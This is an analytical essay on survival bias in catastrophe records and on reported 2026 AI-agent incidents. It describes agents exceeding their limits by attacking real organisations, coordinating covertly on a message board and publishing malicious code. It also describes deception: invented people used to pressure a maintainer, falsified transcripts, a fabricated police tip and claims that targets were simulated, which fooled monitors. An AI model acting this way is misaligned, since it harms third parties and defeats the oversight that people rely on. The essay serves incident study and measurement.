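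Either alarm might have started a full-scale war, whereas an accident in 1961 nearly set off one bomb. A bomber carrying two four-megaton bombs broke up over North Carolina, and one of them behaved as if the crew had released it over a target. A single safety switch kept it from exploding. According to NTI, lethal fallout from such an explosion could have reached as far as New York. It would have been one of the worst accidents in history, but nearly all of humanity would have survived to know about it.

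Nuclear danger has a middle range of events that would leave many survivors, such as an accidental explosion, a terrorist's bomb or a war between two smaller powers. The only such events so far are the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Survival censoring can't explain why there have been no others, because people would remember such events if they had been common since 1945.

Published estimates exist for the upper end of the scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, cite a study in which more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Most would starve, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In the worst case modelled, out of a world population of 6.7 billion,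 about 360 million people die in the explosions, another 5.3 billion have no food by the end of the second year, and about a billion are left. Australia does better than most countries because its wheat still grows fairly well in the model's colder climate.

Another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would badly damage people's ability to deal with other threats. NTI, however, states that a war between the United States and Russia could end human life. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a decade of Ice Age temperatures amid toxic ruins, but calls extinction debatable and adds that nobody can truly know without fighting the war. That caution about the models is fair, but existing estimates leave very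 large numbers of people alive, so the survivor probability, s, is well above zero for nuclear war and probably close to one. Universities are mostly in cities, so the war would kill a disproportionate share of scholars, but the survivors would still know that it had happened.

### A filter that does not need extinction

A better argument for a nuclear filter accepts that people would survive a nuclear war. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy undergraduate, assumes that many parallel worlds exist and that a nuclear war reduces a world's population by 95 per cent. It compares these worlds to two volcanic islands, only one of which has erupted. If ten people remain on that island and twenty live on the other, half of the islands have erupted but only a third of the islanders live on one that has, because a person picked at random is more likely to live where there are more people.

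For worlds, let X be the chance of a war, A the average population of worlds that have had one, and B the average population of worlds that have not. The share of people with a war in their past is then

AX / (AX + B(1 − X)).

If half of all worlds have a nuclear war and 5 per cent of people survive in each of those, then slightly less than 5 per cent of all the people left alive are in a world that had a war. The essay concludes that not having had a nuclear war is poor evidence that the risk was low. Sandberg's own model gives a similar result, and the bias remains as long as far fewer observers live after a war than would have lived without one.

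This filter is weaker than it looks, even on the essay's own figures. The essay gives each of four famous close calls a 50 per cent chance of ending in war, which leaves a 6 per cent chance of getting through all of them, and then supposes that war before 2020 was 95 per cent likely. With that figure, the formula implies that 49 per cent of all people live in worlds that have had a war. Someone who reasons as a random member of this population would have about an even chance of finding a nuclear war in their world's history, and so learns something from not finding one.

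How much people can learn from a peaceful record depends on how many would survive a war. If one hypothesis made war 95 per cent likely and another made it 5 per cent likely, a history without nuclear war favours the second by 19 to 1 when there is no survival filter. If a war would spare 5 per cent of people, and one counts people as the essay does, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. With the famine model's billion survivors, about 15 per cent of the population, it is nearly 4 to 1. On this reasoning, a peaceful record is still some evidence that war was unlikely, but much weaker evidence if a war would have killed most people.

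*"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, a LessWrong post, reports a simulation with similar results for disasters in general. It modelled 100,000 worlds with disasters that killed from 2 to 100 per cent of the population, and measured how often an average observer would find each kind in the past. Survivable disasters were hardly under-recorded, because populations grew back. When the worst ones also did lasting damage to growth, the average observer underestimated the frequency of the most severe survivable disasters by about half. The author suspects that the real effect is much stronger, partly because humanity seems to have had so many close calls, but the simulation doesn't show that. In both versions, the effect is large only for disasters that kill everyone.

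Few events on record came close to causing human extinction. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an EA Forum post that defends the anthropic shadow, thinks the argument is weak for asteroids, supervolcanoes and arguably nuclear weapons, because scientists know of few or no near misses for total extinction. Even the Toba eruption now looks like a poor example of a near miss, since ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that newer evidence makes it unlikely that humanity almost died out.

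Nuclear accidents stay hidden mostly because of secrecy, and sometimes because of inattention. In 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles that its pilots didn't know about, and nobody noticed the missiles were missing for a day and a half. When the journalist Eric Schlosser asked the US government for its records of nuclear accidents, he received 245 pages that covered only ten years of the Cold War. All five stories in NTI's fact sheet come from the United States or Russia, although it lists seven other countries with nuclear weapons. At least one of those seven has probably had an accident worth reporting.

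### Disease has the fullest scale

The biological record includes events of almost every severity. The last person known to have died of smallpox was a photographer who fell ill in 1978 while working above a virus laboratory in Birmingham. A year later anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Even those epidemics left survivors, and outsiders wrote about what happened.

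Anyone who wants to know how often diseases kill one person, a thousand or fifty million can therefore look at cases, with no need to extrapolate from near misses. Survival censoring affects only the very top of the scale, and natural disease probably doesn't reach it. To cause extinction, a disease would have to infect nearly everyone, in every kind of place where people live, and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do that alone. (A disease that only sterilised people would also leave a whole generation with time to study it.)

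Engineered diseases might cause harm that natural ones can't. The review describes two scenarios from earlier research for the collapse of civilisation, which is well short of extinction. In one, a pandemic of one or more pathogens disrupts law enforcement and supplies of food, water and power. In the other, an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone shows symptoms. Another danger is *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. The biologists who called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria in 2024 think they could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

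Two researchers call the chance that an engineered agent would by itself cause extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the danger as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. On either view, some people in remote places would have a fair chance of escaping most such plagues, so s is probably above zero, though by a smaller margin than for nuclear war.

The long record of natural disease is less useful here than its length suggests, because it includes no plagues designed to kill everyone. They are missing because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has managed to make one, not because such a plague would have left nobody to record it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and failed, and investigators later studied the failure.

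### AI catastrophes do not share one survivor probability

AI failures can range from small incidents, through large accidents that most people survive, to a loss of human control that leaves people alive, and finally to extinction. So far, almost all recorded failures are at the lower end. The post *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone, attributes part of the public's reluctance to act to the large contrast between the harm AI does now and the harm it could do later. This gap makes the AI record resemble the nuclear one, which has many close calls but little between them and the feared catastrophe, whereas the disease record includes many events of intermediate severity.

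The upper part of the AI scale also overlaps with the other two fields. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three ways AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. It could make wars more destructive or more likely to escalate, it could speed up dangerous research in fields such as biology, or people could lose control of a very capable system. If AI helps start a nuclear war, the survivor probability is that of a nuclear war, and if somebody uses AI to design a plague, it is that of an engineered plague. Only loss of control has a separate survivor probability.

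For AI, s is therefore an average over the three routes, weighted by how likely each is. As an illustration, suppose that the routes are equally likely and that people able to study the record remain after 95 per cent of wars, 80 per cent of plagues and 20 per cent of losses of control. Then s is 0.65. If nine catastrophes in ten come from loss of control and the other two routes are equally likely, s is about 0.27. People who agree about what each kind of catastrophe would do can therefore still disagree about whether anyone able to study the record would usually remain after an AI catastrophe, because they expect different kinds.

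Loss of control is the hardest case to judge because people could survive it without knowing it had happened. A system that took power without killing anyone might leave eight billion survivors, which by a simple count would make this the least filtered catastrophe of all. But those survivors would depend on news, logs and archives that the system might control, and if the change had been gradual, they might believe that their governments were still in charge. The event would then be missing from the record because nobody had detected it, much as six nuclear missiles once went unnoticed for a day and a half.

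Extinction would leave no human witnesses, so its likelihood relative to milder outcomes matters a great deal. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues that killing off humans "wouldn't be that easy" for AI. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, a report on the same research, identifies him as Michael Vermeer and describes his view that extinction by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war. But in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad. The survey combines extinction with outcomes people might survive, so it can't determine the value of s.

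Isolation protects people from fallout and infection, but a hostile AI system that regarded the remaining humans as an obstacle could search for them. This is one reason to expect fewer survivors from such a system than from a bomb or a germ.

### Would an AI left behind count as an observer?

If an AI system killed everyone and kept running, it might have better records of the event than human historians have had of any event. If such a system counts as an observer, even human extinction leaves an observer behind, so s is 1 under a literal reading of the definition.

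The definition of an observer may require only the ability to study a record, in which case a capable AI system meets it whether or not it is conscious. But the self-sampling assumption recommends reasoning as a random member of a group of observers, so anyone who uses it also has to say who belongs to the group. This is the problem of the *reference class*. Sandberg discusses it for *posthumans*, descendants so altered that they might no longer count as people. The usual estimate that 100 billion humans have lived so far leaves out our more animal-like ancestors, so perhaps we should leave out our successors too. The doomsday argument would then predict only that humans will soon become something else. But if every observer counts, anyone who expects a vast posthuman future has to explain why we find ourselves so near the beginning.

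Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, takes a very narrow view of who counts as an observer. He defends the anthropic shadow against the objection that earlier people would have noticed a dangerous past, replying that "qualified observers" appeared only about fifty years ago. If observers qualify by being able to reason about selection effects, the category excludes Isaac Newton but may well include an AI system that can work through the doomsday argument.

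How observers are counted can change the result completely. Suppose there are a thousand worlds, half of which suffer an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, while each of the others has ten billion people. If only humans count, no observer has an AI catastrophe in their past. If AI systems also count and each ruined world runs 90 billion copies of one, the formula from *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* implies that 90 per cent of observers have a catastrophe in their past. If the safe worlds run 90 billion copies as well, the share is 47 per cent. If all the copies in a world count as a single observer, the share is practically zero again. No experiment could establish which count is correct, which is a good reason not to let an estimate of AI risk depend on the choice.

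Karlin speculates in *Anthropic shadow geopolitics* that worlds which "make it" remember or simulate their history, while worlds that die do neither. An AI system that outlived humanity and simulated the 2020s would blur this distinction, because its simulated people would believe they were living before a catastrophe that had already happened.

This is not much help to people now, because an AI's records of human extinction would exist only after the extinction, when nobody would be left to read them. Thomas's Martians could help because they lived at the same time as the people on Earth and could exchange information with them. A reader in 2026 who wants to know how often AI systems wipe out their makers has only records from before any such event, and those records are the same whether or not an AI would survive to continue them.

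In principle, the evidence could come from beyond Earth. Physicists checked whether particle collisions could destroy planets by looking for the extra supernovae that such disasters would cause, and Sandberg regards this evidence as free of survival bias. A similar check for AI would look for systems that outlived their makers on other planets and spread through space. Astronomers have found none, but this could mean that intelligent life is very rare. Turchin lists a further problem with this kind of check. If a wave of colonisation travels at nearly the speed of light and consumes everything it reaches, observers can exist only where it has not yet arrived.

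### Kind or degree?

| Field | Severities seen so far | Likely survivors of the worst case | Main reason events go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Many accidents and false alarms, two bombed cities, nothing larger | Probably hundreds of millions or more, though models disagree | Military secrecy |
| Natural disease and laboratory leaks | Almost everything from one death to most of a continent's people | Most of humanity | Missed diagnoses, lost records and official denial |
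| Engineered disease | Failed attempts and small attacks | Probably some people in remote places, possibly nobody | Secret programmes and uncertain origins |
| AI, with people left alive | Mostly small failures | Up to billions, who may be neither free nor informed | Failures that nobody detects or discloses |
| AI, with human extinction | None | No people, perhaps AI systems | Survival censoring |

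The strongest argument that AI failures differ in kind from nuclear or biological ones is that AI can fail in small, repeatable ways. Developers can run a system thousands of times in a closed environment and observe how it behaves, but nobody can run a small-scale test of whether a nuclear war would spread. A loss of control over AI also need not kill anybody, whereas a nuclear war or a lethal plague does its damage by killing. If most AI catastrophes left people alive, free and aware of what had happened, the record could in time include catastrophes as well as near misses.

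However, the popular claim that AI failures are less filtered by survival compares the mildest AI failures with the worst nuclear and biological events. Close calls leave witnesses in all three fields, and so would most events of moderate severity. Among the worst cases, AI may well be the most heavily filtered of the three, because a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave many millions of people alive to describe it, while an AI system with the goal of killing everyone might succeed.

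Survival filters AI, nuclear and biological failures to different degrees, but the difference is not one of kind. Nuclear war, engineered disease and AI all have some outcomes that people would live through and perhaps some that they wouldn't, in different proportions. A difference in kind would require one field's catastrophes never to leave anyone to record them. The collapse of the vacuum is an example, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming or survive it. It is uncertain whether AI failures are more or less filtered than the others. That depends on how many of the possible AI catastrophes would leave people who are free to find out what happened, and the failures seen so far are too small to show this.

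## What does the record of AI failures contain, and what is missing from it?

The best-documented AI failures so far happened in 2026, mostly during tests of how well AI systems could hack. Testers give an *agent* (a model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own) a practice target to break into. They often switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out the most the model can do. Each attempt, or *run*, leaves a *transcript* of what the agent wrote and did. In several tests, agents attacked the computers of organisations not involved in them.

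The public learned of some of these failures within days and of others only after more than half a year, though all should have been easy to record because nobody died and most of the transcripts survived. The delay depended more on who happened to be looking than on how serious the failure was.

### A victim that could not name its attacker

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but when it made the announcement it did not know whose model was responsible.

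The agents were OpenAI's, and they had broken into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI described in a technical report how it found out. On 19 July an alarm alerted its staff to a problem in their own research network that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the break-in, and the companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

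OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. The researchers think the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. Early press coverage, such as The Decoder's, had said the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions.

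The review has its own limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the researchers had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team observed both. On 27 June an alarm led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded the store, which crashed on 4 July. OpenAI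 made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

OpenAI publicly described the incidents of May and June only when it had to explain the attack that followed. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have disclosed the earlier incidents. A record built this way includes the small failures that preceded a large one but omits many others, which makes small failures seem more likely to lead to large ones than they are.

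### What a day of searching found

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar cases. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the following day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs and dating back as far as April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, the agents had a live internet connection even though they had been told in their instructions that they had none.

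In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

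Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for up to three months and took about a day to find once someone looked.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. Anthropic disclosed the January incident at least seven months after it happened.

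The later investigation also changed the explanation for the incidents. In July, Anthropic had called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values and judgement, mainly because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the changes made it clearer that the targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. A database that filed these cases under "misconfigured test" in July would still record the events accurately, but the cause it gave would be at least partly wrong.

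### An alarm during a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its case while the agents were still running. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour staff had stopped the tests and isolated the machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

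A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented it.

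AISI published its account on 4 August, only a week after the alarm, but it had detected the behaviour partly by luck. Nobody had built a system to watch what the agents did during the test, so the alarm came from general security monitoring. Tor traffic is unusual enough to attract attention, and an agent that made the same attempts over an ordinary connection might have finished its run unnoticed. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

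### Delays with more than one explanation

Several other cases took months to become public. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, of unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. He writes that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of the Medicare portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

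His own tally, which includes other documented cases, is over 80. He works in the security business, so he has a commercial reason to think the problem is large, and the gap between 30 and 80 may partly reflect different ways of counting. But Anthropic's fourth incident shows that even a company actively searching for incidents can publish too low a total.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a case took so long to emerge. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that the tip went undetected for 72 days. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, describes it as a false murder report that the company hid for more than two months before telling the police. The remedy would have been better monitoring if nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, or a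 law requiring disclosure if somebody did, but the public record shows the same ten-week delay in either case.

Victims can't be relied on to fill such gaps. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. Even a victim who notices an incident may not know that an AI caused it. Hugging Face could tell from the attacker's behaviour that it was an AI agent, but a smaller organisation with poorer logs might have recorded an ordinary intrusion by an unknown hacker. The police in Philadelphia received the false tip, but may have had no way of knowing that a machine had written it.

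### What counts as one incident

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, it listed 44. It scores each incident for *overreach*, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and *deception*, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

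METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not have appeared in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts from the later attack on Hugging Face and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them.

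The sources of the 44 cases also make them unsuitable for measuring how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated. Companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports that accompany its new models, and three from OpenAI. A company that publishes more about its failures will contribute more of them to such a list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

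In the OECD's news-based monitor, by contrast, entries don't always correspond to separate incidents. The August entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), combines attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The September entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers only Anthropic's breaches. Anyone counting entries would probably count Anthropic's breaches twice and the attacks by two companies' agents as one event. The September entry also dates the breaches to between April and July, leaving out the one in January.

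On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance defining an "SI control incident", which could make future records easier to compare. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people.

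National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the means of human oversight or the limits its operator has set on its task. It defines a "control near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An event can meet this definition without coming anywhere near catastrophe. For example, an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment could count even if the agent would only have looked up an answer once outside.

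The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This is reasonable because such cases reveal little about what agents do on their own. But investigators can't apply the definition until they work out why the agent acted as it did, and Anthropic's revised explanation shows how long that can take.

| Who is counting | What counts | What does not |
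|---|---|---|
| OECD, in its definitions | Events that cause actual harm | Escapes that harm nobody, which it calls hazards |
| METR | Steps by an agent clearly against its user's intention | Behaviour in tests designed to provoke it |
| NIST and the other US agencies | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls | Actions that an attacker brought about |
| Anthropic, in its searches | Unauthorised access to real outside systems | Milder cases |
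| AISI, in its review | Actions beyond the scope of the test, even if they failed | Looking around inside the test environment |

AISI's 19 actions include the malicious code that the open-source maintainer rejected. It would probably be a control incident under the American definition, but the OECD would class it only as a hazard. Anthropic might not have counted it in its searches, because the agent never got into the project.

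### Who has to report

The American guidance is voluntary. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to share details of control incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Six days earlier, a new White House task force had told the industry to report cases of out-of-control agents immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber.

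Neither approach covers failures that the company hasn't noticed. The threat of punishment could discourage companies from looking, because a company that never searches its old transcripts won't find failures it could be punished for reporting late. Anthropic's search in July was voluntary, and it led to weeks of bad publicity. Requiring companies to search regularly would remove much of that disincentive, since every company would have to face the results.

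Outside investigators have to consider the same incentives. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their report might deter companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, and compare it to the way plane crashes are investigated.

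Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that no common international record exists either. It proposes that each report of a near miss state the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident, and the effects. Reports in that form would at least let readers tell whether two entries describe the same event.

### Estimating how many are missing

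Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, *capture–recapture*, can also be used to estimate how many failures a set of transcripts contains if two teams search it independently.

Suppose two teams each search 10,000 runs. The first finds 12 incidents and the second finds 10, and 6 incidents appear on both lists. Together they know of 16. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that its search catches about 60 per cent of incidents. If its 12 incidents are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 20. In general, the estimate is

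(number found by the first team × number found by the second team) / number found by both,

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Four incidents have therefore probably escaped both teams. With numbers this small the estimate is rough. If the lists had shared 5 incidents, it would have been 24, and if they had shared 7, about 17.

The calculation assumes that the teams searched the same runs, used the same definition of an incident, and could tell when both had found the same incident. It also assumes that their searches were independent. If the second team knows what the first team found, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

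The most doubtful assumption of capture–recapture is that all incidents are about equally easy to find. Suppose the 10,000 runs contain another 30 incidents in which the agent described its actions so innocently that neither team suspected anything. The true total would then be 50, but the teams' lists would be unchanged, so the estimate would still be 20. The method can estimate how many findable incidents the teams overlooked, but not how many neither could have recognised.

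Anthropic's two searches come close to a real example, though they violate most of the formula's assumptions. The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean no incidents are missing. But the searches covered different sets of transcripts, and the first missed the January incident because it never examined the set that contained it. Anthropic also already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second search.

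The two searches probably shared some blind spots, because both relied on AI to read the transcripts. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they would have accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. The big search did find that incident, but similar reasoning in other transcripts could have caused it to miss other incidents.

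The large search provides some reassurance because it found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. If it caught just half of such incidents, it would have found all four only about one time in sixteen, so it probably catches more than half of incidents like these. How well it catches subtler ones is unknown, so four is best treated as a minimum count.

People with different evidence would make a better second list, because they would be unlikely to miss the same incidents. Internet providers and the owners of attacked systems have their own logs, which an agent in a test environment can't easily alter. METR now has broad access to Anthropic's transcripts, including some from outside the period of the four incidents. If its staff searched a sample without first seeing Anthropic's results, the overlap between the two sets of findings would give the first reasonable estimate of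 how many incidents such reviews miss.

### Rates that cannot be combined

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents misbehave without a count of the opportunities they had. Anthropic's first search found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. Combining the two gives 16 in 141,128, or about 1 in 8,800, which does not match the rate in either set of tests.

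The two sets of tests differed in important ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's got it by mistake. AISI's task was also hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts, and the most serious attempts in its tests all failed. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might have been close to zero.

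AISI's rate also depends on which models it tested and how often. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Fewer runs of Mythos 5 would have lowered the overall rate without making any model safer. The 10 affected runs were also not 10 independent events, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Eurasia Review rightly warns against treating these results as a failure rate for commercial products.

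Anthropic's figures show how much the denominator matters. After the second search, the company knew of 7 affected runs, and the number of transcripts had grown from about 141,000 to about 481 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold, from 1 in 23,500 to 1 in 69 million, even though the company had just discovered another incident. Most of the additional transcripts came from work in which an agent had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had a live connection and instructions to break into something.

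The numerator is just as hard to choose for the Hugging Face attack. Tens of thousands of agents were working on OpenAI's tests, and about 700 joined the attack, which could be counted as 700 incidents or as one. The agents shared their discoveries on the message board, so most of the 700 were using what others had already found. Counting the attack as one incident is better for estimating how often such attacks begin. The figure of 700 helps in estimating how likely an agent is to join an attack already under way, but only when compared with the number of agents that knew of the attack and did not join.

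Anthropic's four incidents remained unknown, the oldest for more than half a year, because nobody had searched for them. The transcripts were intact and the people who could have reported the incidents were alive throughout, so a record can be badly incomplete even without survival censoring. Anthropic began searching only because OpenAI had just disclosed an attack of its own, and without that disclosure the public might still not know about the incidents. The surge of recorded incidents in the summer of 2026 may reflect the search for old failures as much as an increase in new ones.

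## What can a count of incidents say about the rate of catastrophe?

A count of near misses is almost no help in estimating how often to expect a catastrophe without some independent idea of how likely each incident was to escalate. This would be true even if one list accurately recorded every AI failure in the world, the danger stayed the same from year to year, and survival counted as ordinary evidence, as Thomas argues it should. Nobody who studies real incidents will have conditions this good.

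### Fifty incidents and no catastrophe

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians can use the *rule of three* to say with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is at most about 3/n. The rule works because an event with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of not occurring in n trials, and that chance falls below 5 per cent when p is above about 3/n. For example, an inspector who tests 600 fire extinguishers and finds that they all work can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 200.

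The rule also works for time. If no event occurs in E years, the yearly rate is at most about 3/E. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that operators would need about 300 years of trouble-free running to show that a unit's rate of catastrophic loss is below 0.01 a year. They could finish in one year by running 300 units at once. There is only one human world, so the same test for AI catastrophe would take the full 300 years.

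Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate even with many copies of a system. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To prove this from flight hours alone, an airline would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a similar theorem about tests of AI models. Once a kind of harm is rare enough compared with the number of trials testers can run, a test that finds no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied its prompts.

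If a year has 50 AI incidents and no catastrophe, the rule of three puts the escalation probability, c, at no more than about 3/50, or 6 per cent. With 50 incidents a year, the hazard rate is then at most about 50 × 0.06, or 3 catastrophes a year. Someone who knew only that a year had passed without a catastrophe would calculate the same limit, 3/1, or 3 a year.

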